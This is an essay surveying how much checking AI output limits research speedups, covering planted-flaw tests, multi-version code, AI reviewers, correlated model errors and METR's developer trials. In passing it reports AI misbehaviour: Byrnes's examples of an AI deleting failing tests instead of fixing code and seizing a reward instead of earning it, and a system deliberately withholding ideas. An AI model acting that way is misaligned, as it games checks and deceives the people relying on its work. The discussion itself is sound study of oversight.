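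Leike's 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, contains a partial answer. A person who can't find the bugs in a large program can still confirm the ones an AI assistant points out. With a good enough assistant, people could accept alignment research that has no flaws they would recognise if shown them. But this depends on the assistant finding those flaws, and when it finds none, nobody can directly confirm that there are none.

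Researchers can estimate a search's detection rate by planting flaws, as programmers do in mutation testing. Leike describes a trial in which someone adds a subtle flaw to a real answer. Evaluators then see either the original or the flawed version, some with an assistant and some without, and try to find the flaw. If assisted evaluators find most of the planted flaws, then finding none in other work is fairly good evidence that it has none. But the planted flaws have to resemble real ones, which is hard to arrange. In one such study, they may have been too easy to find. An assistant might also learn to detect that a text has been altered without identifying what is wrong with it. And researchers wouldn't think to plant a mistaken assumption that their whole field shares.

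Wentworth goes further, arguing that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one meant a death sentence. The first replier answered that nobody would be competent to write papers either if including an error carried the same penalty. That is a fair answer, because the comparison has to hold writers and reviewers to the same standard of reliability. Raising that standard slows both jobs, and neither side offers measurements of which slows down more.

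### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith replies that researchers in other fields also can't confirm that an AI system has missed nothing, but they make progress anyway. For example, a company that asks an AI system for a better language model design can test whatever the system suggests, but can't verify that it didn't overlook a still better one. Carlsmith therefore doesn't think this difficulty makes alignment research harder to automate than other science, provided the system isn't deliberately holding ideas back. Wentworth roughly agreed with the comparison, but took it to mean that AI systems may be bad at ordinary science as well.

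The comparison works better for missed improvements than for missed flaws. If the company overlooks the best design, the one it tested still works as well as the test showed, whereas a researcher's result may be worthless if they overlook a confounding variable.

Researchers in other sciences do find many of the flaws they first miss, but often because other people repeat an experiment or try to build on a result. This can take years, as it did with Kempe's proof. Carlsmith's reply is therefore good evidence that research can progress without complete checks, but weaker evidence that one researcher can check a result with little effort before relying on it. The reply also applies mainly to work that experiments or formal methods can test. Carlsmith thinks people have a much poorer record of judging conceptual work, where disagreements tend to persist.

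### What complexity theory proves about research

A problem belongs to NP only if someone can state exactly what counts as a solution. Factoring meets this condition, but most research questions don't. In the comments on Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), one reader gave the example of choosing the best fridge according to your own long-term values. You can't write a program that recognises the right fridge, because you can't state those values precisely. Another reader replied that this makes the choice a different sort of thing from the problems that complexity theorists study, but doesn't show how much computation it needs.

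The same is true of the question of whether a training method makes AI systems honest. Until researchers agree on a definition of honesty that a procedure can test, complexity theory can't be used to determine how hard the answer is to check. This objection applies equally to Wentworth's halting example and the analogy with NP.

Even for formal problems, the theory describes how the number of steps grows with problem size in the worst case. It doesn't give the ratio of checking time to working time, which determines the speedup. In the earlier ten-hour example, an eight-hour check would still be easier than the task, but the researcher would lose time by using AI.

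Sometimes only part of a result is quick to check. Suppose someone concludes from the factoring of an RSA number that well-funded organisations can break 1,024-bit keys. Multiplying the two factors confirms that they are correct, but the conclusion depends on estimates of how the computation grows with key length and how much hardware those organisations have. The analogy with NP fits best where researchers can specify a test in advance, as with formal proofs or the measurable alignment work that Leike listed in January 2026.

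Outside those areas, the optimists' case rests on experience, which the two sides interpret differently. Wentworth thinks that most household goods have flaws that buyers don't notice, such as desk and screen positions that slowly give the owner a sore neck. A commenter on Wentworth's post replied that noticing such flaws is still easier than designing a better product from scratch, and that Christiano claimed only that checking is easier than producing, not that it is easy.

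The commenter is right that the speedup should be measured against doing the work by hand, as long as the check is reliable enough for the purpose. Wentworth is concerned with delegating the alignment of an AI system whose failure could be fatal. In that case, if even one property necessary for safety is hard to verify, people can't rely on the work, however quickly they can check everything else.

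## The view that machines can do the checking

Christiano and Wentworth disagree about how hard it is for people to check work, but their dispute matters less if machines can do most of the checking. In December 2025, Cunningham predicted that documents will come with a checklist of properties that several AI models have verified. The sample checklist has columns for Claude, Gemini and GPT, and rows for whether the facts are accurate, the logic is consistent, the central idea is new and the writing is readable. Cunningham also recommends asking a model for both an answer and a way to verify it, so that one large check becomes many small ones.

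The speedup formula counts only human hours. If machines did all the checking in the ten-hour example, the task would take 2.5 hours, a speedup of 4×. If the AI system also repaired its own rejected work, only the half hour of instruction would remain, and the speedup would be 20×.

Cunningham's own examples suggest why human checking time rarely falls to zero. Verifying that code fulfils a specification takes much more effort than verifying that it passes a specific test, and somebody still has to make sure that the test is the right one.

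### Tests written before the code

The researcher writes the unit tests first, and an AI system then writes the code. Whenever a test fails, the system tries again, and the researcher doesn't have to look at the code until it passes them all. (A proof assistant does a similar job for the steps of a formal proof.)

The tests are written before the code because tests written afterwards can inherit the code's mistakes. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, cites a finding by Konstantinou and colleagues that AI-generated tests tend to capture what a program does rather than what its author intended.

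Zietsman (2026) planted a bug in a function that estimates an interest rate between two known ones. The function used a straight line instead of log-linear interpolation, which is the market convention. A test containing the conventional answer exposed the bug. Claude reviewed the same code five times without being given the convention, and judged it correct every time. In a later trial, four models each reviewed another function five times, and all 20 reviews missed a violation of a medical coding rule. The comparison gives the tests an advantage, because Zietsman aimed them at bugs whose location was already known. Claude did find all five bugs of a more ordinary kind, such as a loop that ends at the wrong point.

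When someone can state a rule exactly, a simple program usually applies it more reliably than an AI model. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) compares the two on research claims with planted faults. Given the same evidence, the program judged all 504 cases correctly, while two AI judges got 458 and 385 right. In *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026), rule-based checks found all 27 planted defects in medical manuscripts and their code, while an AI reviewer with a single prompt found 11. Both teams chose which faults to plant, which probably helped their own rules.

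Such rules detect only the errors they cover. One of Dong's checks traced every number in a report back to a results file and a run log. It flagged all 49 reports in which the three disagreed, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong number, for instance one a thousand times too large, appeared in all three.

The researcher therefore still has to choose the inputs and work out the right answers. An agent can write the tests, but it may build the same wrong method into both the tests and the code. Someone also has to make sure the checks run. *Complexity and Scale in AI-Assisted Workflow Management* (2026) describes a written rule against a particular programming construct. The rule changed nothing for weeks, until AI reviewers checked the code against it.

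### A second implementation

Another method is to give the same specification to two AI systems that can't see each other's work, run both programs on the same inputs and compare the outputs. If the specification allows only one answer, any disagreement proves that at least one program is wrong. This works even on real data for which no ground truth exists. Agreement is harder to interpret, because both programs may contain the same mistake.

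Engineers call the general idea N-version programming. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested it by having 27 programmers at two universities independently write their own versions of the same missile-defence program. Across a million random tests, the programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 produced a program that passed an entry test of 200 cases. On a million inputs, two or more of these programs failed on the same input 429 times. If their failures had been independent, the expected number would have been 115.

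Many of the failures came from one mistake in geometry. The program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but this isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a line, the circle through them can be enormous. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three programming languages.

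Combining programs still helped. When Ron and colleagues let every possible group of three vote on each answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one bad program that failed 10,469 times. The other programs averaged about 173 failures.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and 12 models, most of them small or old by now. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. This was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, and the figure fell to 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Asking for unconventional solutions made almost no difference. The programs' failures overlapped most on inputs at the limits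 of what a problem permits, which people are also likely to miss when they write tests.

With this method, the researcher has to write a clear specification and settle the disagreements, some of which don't come from bugs. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, two ways of testing an angle were equivalent in exact arithmetic but gave different answers near the threshold, because the specification treated nearly equal numbers as equal. Research questions leave much more room for such disagreements. Two analysts who estimate the effect of a training method may exclude different runs for good reasons, and someone then has to decide which choice suits the question.

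### Models that review code and analyses

A reviewing model reads the work, sometimes runs it, and lists anything that looks suspicious. A person or another agent then decides which items are real problems. Unlike a test, a reviewing model can find a fault that nobody anticipated.

Anthropic's 2026 article *When AI builds itself* describes a Claude reviewer that reads every proposed change to the company's code. Anthropic looked back at past incidents on claude.ai and found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them before release. The checks in use at the time had missed all of those bugs, so catching a third is an improvement. But the figure covers only bugs that caused incidents, not bugs in general. It may be a poor guide to research code, because a silent error in an analysis causes no incident and would never be counted. Anthropic also reports that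 human code review has become a bottleneck, even with the automated reviewer in place.

False alarms are one reason that review still takes human time. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the reviewer that OpenAI uses on all its internal code changes. They want it to raise a point only if the expected saving exceeds the time a person needs to verify it plus the expected harm from a false alarm, so they accept that it misses somewhat more bugs. Programmers changed their code in response to 53% of its comments on human-written changes and 46% of its comments on changes by OpenAI's coding agent.

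Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that engineers mark less than 1% of its automated reviewer's findings as incorrect. The share that are wrong may be higher, since engineers can ignore a finding without marking it. Each review takes about 20 minutes of machine time. The findings neither approve nor block a change, according to Anthropic's product documentation (*Code Review*), so people still make that decision.

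*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) reports the most detailed trial for research code. Its AI agents write their own tools for analysing X-ray observations. The developers planted 65 faults in the tools, such as invented values and reversed signs, and prepared 69 changes with no planted fault. Automatic checks stopped 18 of the faults, and a reviewing model stopped 46 of the remaining 47. When the developers switched the reviewer off, 46 faults got through. The reviewer was most useful where the tests were poor, stopping all 15 wrong results that the accompanying tests had missed.

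It also rejected 40 of the 69 changes without a planted fault, although most of its objections were to real weaknesses. These rejections took no human time, because the system sends rejected work back to the coding agent, but they did use up the agent's attempts. With one coding model, three of ten jobs failed because the agent ran out of attempts before its work passed review.

The same system made a mistake in interpretation that none of its checks caught. It found a strong correlation between the polarisation and energy of X-rays from several black holes. But gas in front of one source absorbs the less energetic X-rays, which makes that source look more energetic than it is. Two observations of this source contributed to the correlation, and the human researchers pointed out the problem.

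Dong measured how often an AI reviewer flags good work and how often it flags bad work. Tests written by scientists determined which pieces of scientific code were faulty, and Dong planted the faults in the data tables. The table below compares these results with those from the astrophysics trial.

| Work under review | Faulty items flagged | Fault-free items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics tools | 98% | 58% |
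| Scientific code, one reading | 62% | 20% |
| Scientific code, eight readings | 73% | 36% |
| General-purpose code, eight readings | 30% | 16% |
| Data tables, four readings | 46% | 3% |

The general-purpose code had already passed one set of tests, so its remaining faults were probably harder to find. Some of the flags on "fault-free" items were justified, because the benchmark's tests and Dong's own materials contained mistakes. Even so, a reviewer can raise its detection rate by flagging more items, so that rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

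Suppose the reviewer with eight readings goes through 100 outputs from the ten-hour example, of which 20 are wrong. It flags about 15 of the wrong ones and 29 of the right ones. If the researcher spends an hour on each flagged output, always reaches the right verdict and accepts the rest unread, checking takes less than half as long as spending an hour on every output, and the speedup rises from 2.9× to 4.2×. But about 6% of the accepted outputs are now wrong, whereas none were when the researcher checked everything and caught every error.

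People may also skip the work of checking whether the problems an AI reviewer flags are real. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged AI-written reviews of papers from Nature journals. In one comment, a scientist accepted a finding of data leakage after confirming it in the code. In another, a scientist wrote, "I didn't manually go through the code to verify the claim." In several others, scientists said they had checked the AI reviewer's point with Claude Code, another AI tool.

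How well an AI reviewer does also depends on what it is given to check. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested an AI auditor that looked through AI-run research projects for problems such as reporting only the best of many results. With only the finished paper, the auditor did about as well as chance. It did much better with the logs and code, since the logs contain results that the paper leaves out. A researcher who wants to rely on such an auditor has to make sure the AI system doing the research keeps full logs.

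### Checkers that miss the same errors

Suppose two checkers each miss 30% of errors. If their misses are independent, the second also misses 30% of the errors that got past the first, so together they miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If they miss exactly the same errors, the second catches nothing new, and together they miss 30%. If the second misses half of the errors that got past the first, together they miss 15%.

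This makes a large difference to a paper that rests on ten outputs. With one such checker and an AI system that is right 80% of the time, the chance that ten accepted outputs are all right was 49%. An independent second checker raises it to 80%, but one with identical blind spots leaves it at 49%. (The same reasoning applies to several pieces of evidence that an AI model is safe.)

Different models share many mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this overlap probably comes from wrong answers that would also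 tempt people. Shared errors matter most when a researcher compares two implementations, because matching wrong answers look like confirmation.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4%. When models disagree, it may therefore be better to have a person check the answer than to take a vote.

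Running one AI model several times can add even less. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), an AI auditor searched 24 medical prediction models for a planted flaw, three times each, and found it in 69 of 72 runs. But the three runs on each prediction model always gave the same result, so the 72 runs provided no more evidence than 24 would have.

Catalini and colleagues warn of an "illusion of AI-led verification". In their model, the cost of AI checking falls as computing power grows, so more tasks appear cheap enough to verify. If the AI checker has the same blind spots as the system that did the work, errors accumulate while the share of work that counts as verified holds steady, and people trust the output more than they should.

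Anthropic's result does little to answer this warning, because the company presents it as Claude catching mistakes that its engineers had missed, which hardly tests whether Claude finds its own. At OpenAI, where the same underlying model writes and reviews code, Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer caught a smaller share of the known bugs in AI-written code than in human-written code. This could be because the model overlooks the same kinds of mistakes it makes, or because the bugs in the AI-written code were harder to find.

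In Dong's comparison, the model that wrote the scientific code flagged about 26% of the faulty pieces and 18% of the correct ones, so its verdict did little to distinguish between them. A model from another company flagged 73% of the faulty pieces and 36% of the correct ones. The difference may not be due only to using another company's model, because the two models may also differ in ability.

None of these studies found that checkers miss all the same errors. Catalini and colleagues assume that the overlap is very large, but voting in Nogueira and colleagues' study still achieved almost half of the ideal gain. The risk of false confidence comes mainly from multiplying miss rates as if they were independent. A researcher can avoid this by planting errors and counting how many both checkers miss.

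Two different kinds of check seem to miss the same faults less often than two AI models do. In Dong's study of data tables, a program with rules taken from the data's documentation missed 48 of 140 faulty tables, and the AI reviewer missed 75. Both missed 28, close to the 26 expected if their misses were independent. The exact overlap depends on the kinds of fault Dong planted. The program and the reviewer missed different tables because the program reliably found faults that a rule can describe, such as a temperature outside its possible range, while the reviewer found some that require reading several columns together. Someone has to write the rules, but they then apply to every later data set with the same format.

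## The view that most output needs little checking, or that other limits come first

Some researchers doubt that AI output usually needs close checking, because even a quick check wastes time if the error it would catch does little harm or would be obvious anyway. A mislabelled axis on a private plot may lose someone only a minute, and a researcher can see that a script has crashed without having it reviewed. Others accept that close checking is usually needed, but think research runs short of something else first, such as ideas, computing power or laboratory time.

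### Errors that people notice without checking

Imagine an investor who gives an AI system $100,000 and promises it a reward if the investor can later withdraw $1 billion from the same account. After the withdrawal, the investor waits a year before giving the reward, which leaves time for accountants, lawyers and the police to find anything illegal. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Reward button alignment*, uses this arrangement to argue that people can get valuable work from AI without any special skill at judging it. (Byrnes considers it a terrible plan for safety, because a capable enough system would seize the reward instead of earning it.)

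Byrnes made the same argument in a comment on Carlsmith's essay, calling work that is hard to evaluate an edge case. Carlsmith's reply summarised the view as the claim that people can evaluate almost anything by waiting to see whether it fails. In Byrnes's examples, an AI system asked to fix code may delete the failing tests instead, but people notice that the code still doesn't work, and people at a company with a bad head of marketing notice that new customers have stopped coming. Byrnes made exceptions for alignment research and for work such as bridge design, where failure comes late and is catastrophic.

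This works better for products than for findings, because customers complain about a bad product, but nobody complains about an average age of 46 that should have been 41. A field can also go for years without noticing that its published numbers are wrong. Briggs, in *As AI Lowers the Cost of Research, Adjudication and Attention Will Become the Bottlenecks*, cites evidence that published significant estimates in political science are about three times as large as those found when researchers repeat the studies. The main causes are small samples and a preference for publishing significant results, so the figure shows that wrong numbers can persist but is little evidence about faulty code.

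### When a check pays

The speedup formula leaves out the harm from errors that get through. Let *L* be the hours lost when one does, including any time spent redoing the work later. As before, *h* is the time the task takes by hand, *c* the time spent checking, *p* the chance that the output is right and *s* the detection rate. A researcher who skips the check expects to lose

(1 − *p*) × *L*

hours to errors. A researcher who checks spends *c* hours, redoes the wrong outputs that the check catches, and loses *L* hours on each one it misses:

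*c* + (1 − *p*) × [*s* × *h* + (1 − *s*) × *L*]

The check pays when the second total is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

*c* < *s* × (1 − *p*) × (*L* − *h*)

The right-hand side is the chance of catching an error multiplied by the hours saved by catching it now.

Suppose an AI system gets a ten-hour task right 90% of the time, and a check catches 70% of its errors. If a missed error would take up 100 hours, the check is worth making as long as it takes less than 6.3 hours. If a missed error would take up 12 hours, ten to redo the work and two wasted before anyone noticed, the check must take less than about 8 minutes. If a missed error would take up less time than redoing the work, even an instant check isn't worth making, unless the researcher is willing to discard the faulty output without redoing the work.

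The quality expert W. Edwards Deming proposed a similar rule for factories in 1986 (Baudin, 2017). Under his rule, a factory should inspect every incoming part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one, and should inspect none otherwise. The rule above reduces to Deming's if the check catches every error and redoing the work costs nothing. Deming's rule assumes a stable process with a known defect rate, which is a strong assumption for an AI system whose developer updates it every few months and whose user gives it a different kind of task each day.

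Researchers choose how long to check as well as whether to check. In the earlier illustration, each hour of checking caught half of the remaining errors. With a possible loss of 100 hours, the first hour of checking saves 4.5 hours on average, the second 2.25 and the third just over one. The fourth saves only about half an hour, so it isn't worth doing. With a possible loss of 1,000 hours, it is worth checking for six hours instead of three. With a possible loss of 12 hours, even the first hour of checking saves less than an hour. If real checks behave like this, a rough estimate of *L* is often good enough, because doubling *L* adds only about an hour of checking.

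For silent errors, though, even a rough estimate is hard to make. People learn how much damage errors do from the ones they find, and they find the obvious ones soonest, when little work depends on them. A researcher who lost an hour to each of their last ten bugs might set *L* at one hour. But those ten don't include, for example, a faulty exclusion rule that nobody has found yet, which does more damage with every analysis that uses the same data.

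How much checking is worthwhile also depends on whose time the researcher counts. If an error would waste 40 hours of the researcher's time and 60 hours of other people's, it is worth checking for up to 6.3 hours if the researcher counts everyone's time, but only up to 2.1 hours if they count just their own.

### Exploratory work and published findings

Byrnes's argument applies best to exploratory work. Suppose a researcher has an agent try 40 variations of a training method and plans to rerun the three most promising ones carefully. If a bug makes a useless variation look good, the rerun will probably expose it, and the researcher will have lost a few hours. Checking all 40 scripts line by line would take far longer.

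But researchers rerun only the variations that look good, so they won't find a bug that makes a good variation look useless. The missed discovery could be worth far more than a few hours. An easy precaution is to include a variation that the researcher already knows to work and see whether it comes out well.

Anthropic staff already seem to follow something like the rule. In a 2025 survey and interviews, Anthropic found that its engineers tend to delegate work that is easy to check or low-stakes, such as "throwaway debug or research code". They also said 27% of the work they did with Claude, some of it exploratory, would not have happened otherwise. Yet most said they could fully delegate only 0–20% of their work. This is evidence against the idea that most output needs little checking, although today's models are more reliable.

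Researchers sometimes keep using code they meant to discard. A script written for a first look at the data may later produce the main figure of a paper, and *L* then jumps from a few hours to hundreds. The time to check the script is when its use changes, which is easy to overlook because the code itself hasn't changed.

Byrnes's argument therefore qualifies the claim that checking time limits what researchers gain, but doesn't refute it. The same script can take a minute to check for a private plot and a day for a published figure.

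### Scott Cunningham on verification as the new bottleneck

"Verification is the new bottleneck" has become a common slogan among researchers who use AI agents. The economist Scott Cunningham (2026), in *Returning home update*, examines the idea with a standard cost-benefit diagram. A researcher takes on the most valuable projects first and stops when the next one isn't worth the effort. AI agents cut the effort a project takes almost to zero. The researcher can then do the old projects in much less time and take on new ones that weren't worth the effort before.

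The diagram leaves out the knowledge researchers used to gain about an analysis by doing it by hand. This knowledge helped them judge whether the analysis was right. When an agent does the work, they lose it even for the kinds of project they used to do themselves. They may be unable to check some of the new projects at all.

The total number of errors can rise even if AI makes fewer mistakes per project, because people finish more projects. Someone who used to finish four analyses a year, with 10% of them wrong, produced one wrong analysis every two and a half years. At 20 analyses a year and a 5% error rate, they produce one every year. How much output grows depends on how many worthwhile projects were previously too much work to do, and Scott Cunningham expects that in the long run there are many.

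The diagram overstates this growth if researchers check their work. The time a project takes falls almost to zero only for researchers who skip the check. For everyone else, it falls to the time needed for instructions, checking and repairs, so they will stop adding projects much sooner. The growth in new work is therefore partly a result of not checking, and a journal that required authors to prove they had checked would reduce it.

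Scott Cunningham has since moved towards a different slogan, that understanding is the new bottleneck. AI agents may learn to verify work as well as they produce it, but that wouldn't make the researcher understand it. Researchers may not be able to regain that understanding in the hours they save, since it may only ever have been a by-product of doing the work. Cunningham noticed that he was skimming and approving an agent's changes, and he is now trying out a tool that has Claude prepare slides about the work and then test him with multiple-choice questions. Where the researcher has to answer for the method, such quizzes add to the work of checking. His new slogan therefore supports the claim that checking limits what researchers gain from AI, and weakens the hope that machines can take over the checking.

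He also rejects the kind of trade-off behind the rule for when a check is worthwhile. He thinks researchers who aim for an "optimal" number of errors will get used to errors, so they should require zero. No finite check can guarantee zero errors, but aiming for it has some merit as a working habit, because people who estimate *L* from the errors they happened to find will tend to set it too low.

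### Ideas, experiments and computing power

In *AI-integrated research; a novel tradeoff and partial solution*, Fletcher responded to another of Scott Cunningham's posts by arguing that AI "reallocates bottlenecks" as well as making research faster. People disagree about where the bottleneck goes next. Briggs thinks the scarce inputs now are good taste in questions, data that others can't get, the capacity for fieldwork, and judgement about which analyses to trust. Briggs expects the main difficulty later to be deciding which of a great many papers to believe and read.

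Briggs divides the question of whether to believe a claim into three: whether the claim is coherent, whether the researchers tested it properly, and whether new data would give a similar result. AI may soon do most of the work on the first two, since they mainly involve information that already exists. The third requires someone to collect new data, and a survey of villages takes about as long as it did before AI.

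The same goes for machines. If a training experiment needs two weeks on the only chips a group has, it takes two weeks however quickly an agent wrote the code. But AI can help researchers learn more from a limited number of experiments by helping them choose which to run. Iyer, in *Does AI speed up research?*, gives the example of AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Biologists had determined about 170,000 structures by experiment in 50 years, and there are now more than 200 million predicted ones. Laboratory procedures haven't changed, but biologists have a better idea of which proteins are worth making. A laboratory that can test ten compounds a month would triple its discoveries if three of the ten worked instead of one.

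In cases like this, the experiment is also the check, because testing a compound is how the laboratory finds out whether the AI system's suggestion was right. People who disagree about whether the bottleneck is experiments or verification may be describing the same weeks of waiting, and differ only over whether to count them as checking.

### Jones's model of research bottlenecks

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, offers a way to calculate how much such limits matter. In Jones's model, research is a large set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines, and the rate of progress is a kind of average of their outputs. A parameter, *θ*, sets the kind of average. At *θ* = 1 it is the ordinary mean, so a huge improvement in one task can make up for weakness elsewhere. At *θ* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which the weakest tasks dominate. Amdahl's law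 is an example of the harmonic case.

Machines, materials and buildings account for about a third of research spending. Suppose that *θ* is −1 and that all the tasks behind this third become infinitely productive. The rate of progress then rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − 1/3)² = 2.25

Amdahl's law alone would give a gain of 1.5. The other factor of 1.5 comes from spending the money that used to go to those tasks on more of everything else. If AI can do only half of those tasks, and inputs such as microscopes and electricity make up the rest, the gain is 1.44.

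Automating more of the tasks that people do has a much larger effect. With infinitely good machines, automating a quarter of these tasks would allow a fourfold gain, and automating 90% would allow a 225-fold gain. A tenfold gain requires automating slightly more than half of them, however good the machines are.

These figures depend heavily on *θ*. Jones takes the value of −1 from an earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated it separately for hundreds of fields and found about −1 in the median field. That study compared teams made up of different people, and people may be easier or harder to substitute for one another than tasks are. Jones also appeals to experience, noting that a computer can do in a minute a regression that would take a lifetime by hand, yet economists don't understand the economy millions of times faster than they used to.

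In the model, checking is one more task that people or AI may do. By the same formula, making checking free would speed up progress by a factor of 1.23 if it took 10% of a field's spending, and by a factor of 4 if it took half. As AI makes other tasks cheaper, checking should take a growing share of spending, so it could become the main limit in a field where it hardly matters today.

None of this contradicts the claim that AI speeds research up *only* where checking takes little effort, because this can be necessary for a large speedup without being sufficient. But the model does count against the expectation that research will speed up enormously as soon as someone solves the problem of checking.

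### Telling a shortage of judgement from a shortage of checking

Iyer argues that the main limit is research taste, the ability to pick questions worth asking. As evidence, Iyer cites a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which an AI agent is like a robot that picks only the low apples on a tree. As of March 2026, agents could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of a professional's work, but running an agent twice didn't produce two weeks' worth. Iyer concludes that AI lacks the taste for groundbreaking ideas, but makes an exception for fields such as mathematics, where results are easy to verify.

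That exception is a problem for the argument, because if AI does worst where results are hard to verify, the shortage could be one of verification. An agent might propose excellent ideas in sociology that nobody can tell apart from its bad ones. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) don't settle the question either, because they assume in their model of AI in science that human judgement is indispensable.

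Data on expertise are ambiguous in the same way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent. People made most of the decisions about what to do, Claude made most of those about how to do it, and sessions succeeded more often when the person knew more about the subject. But experts both ask for better things and spot mistakes sooner, and we can't tell from the success rate how much each contributed.

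A backlog of unchecked analyses is evidence of a shortage of checking only if the researcher would use those analyses once someone had checked them. An agent running overnight can produce such a backlog in any field. If the unused analyses are already known to be correct, the backlog suggests a shortage of judgement instead.

An experiment would be more informative. Jones suggests estimating *θ* by varying the inputs to research one at a time and measuring how the results change, and the same method could work here. Researchers would be randomly assigned to four groups. The first would get AI output that independent experts had already confirmed to be correct. The second would get unchecked output but have a senior scientist choose their questions. The third would get both the confirmed output and the senior scientist, and the fourth would get neither. If checking is the main limit, the first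 group should produce many more sound and useful results than the fourth, whereas if judgement is the main limit, the second group should.

The experiment would only partly separate the two, because confirming that an analysis is correct doesn't show that it answers the researcher's question. In the earlier school example, noticing that weaker pupils had dropped out takes the same knowledge of schools as designing a better study. Briggs lists deciding which analyses to trust as a scarce form of judgement, but by the definition used here that decision is checking. If the first group gained little, that might be because the experts had done only the easier part of the check.

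## How much time AI-written code saves once checking is counted

Nobody appears to have run that experiment, but several groups have measured how AI affects software developers' productivity. Their results range from a slowdown to an eightfold increase, largely because they measured different things. Some timed people until their code was good enough to use, which includes much of the checking. Others counted how much code was produced, which leaves out the time spent checking it.

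### METR's trial of early 2025

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial at METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read) that they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided, for each of 246 tasks, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

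The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of almost 40%.

The trial counted much of the time spent on checking. In these projects, a developer submits a change as a pull request, and somebody else usually reviews it before merging it into the shared code. The recorded hours include the developer's own checks and any repairs the reviewer asked for, but not the reviewer's time. The projects also had strict standards, so developers couldn't easily save time by submitting careless work.

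Screen recordings from some of the tasks show that when developers could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it.

Suppose a task takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI. If 9% of the time with AI, about 11 minutes, goes to reviewing and cleaning up its output, the task would still take 108 minutes without that work. Reviewing therefore doesn't explain the whole slowdown. The 9% probably understates checking time, though, because the team recorded testing and debugging separately. Developers also lost time on work they threw away. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before starting again by hand, which falls under time spent redoing work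 in the speedup formula.

Becker and colleagues think the setting made AI look worse than it would elsewhere. The developers knew their projects very well, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code, with many unwritten rules that the AI tools had no information about. The tools are also long out of date, so the 19% slowdown is a poor guide to how fast people work now. The developers' mistaken belief that they had sped up matters more today, because many later estimates rely on people's own impressions of their speed.

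### Why the follow-up became unreliable

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) wrote that they no longer trusted the trial because a growing share of developers wouldn't take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more developers.

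Those who did take part were selective about their tasks. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One participant avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Some ran agents in the background while working on something else, which made it hard to report how long each task had taken.

The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, but the plausible range ran from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. METR (2026) thinks these figures likely underestimate the time saved, because the trial was missing the tasks and people AI would help most.

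A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), supports this explanation. It estimated a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The speedup would probably have been larger still on the tasks that developers held back, but the data can't show how much larger.

### Estimates from transcripts and surveys

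METR also tried methods that don't require anyone to give up AI. In one, it collected 5,305 transcripts that seven of its staff had produced with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do each piece of work by hand. Dividing that estimate by the time the staff member spent gave time savings of 1.5× to 13×, depending on the person.

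METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit, partly because people use AI for work they wouldn't otherwise have done. When METR examined eight pull requests from one staff member, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time it would have taken to do everything by hand.

The method also misses some of the time spent checking. It counts a ten-minute window of a person's time only if they typed a message during it. Someone who reads an agent's code for half an hour without typing adds nothing to the total, and neither does a colleague who reviews the code later.

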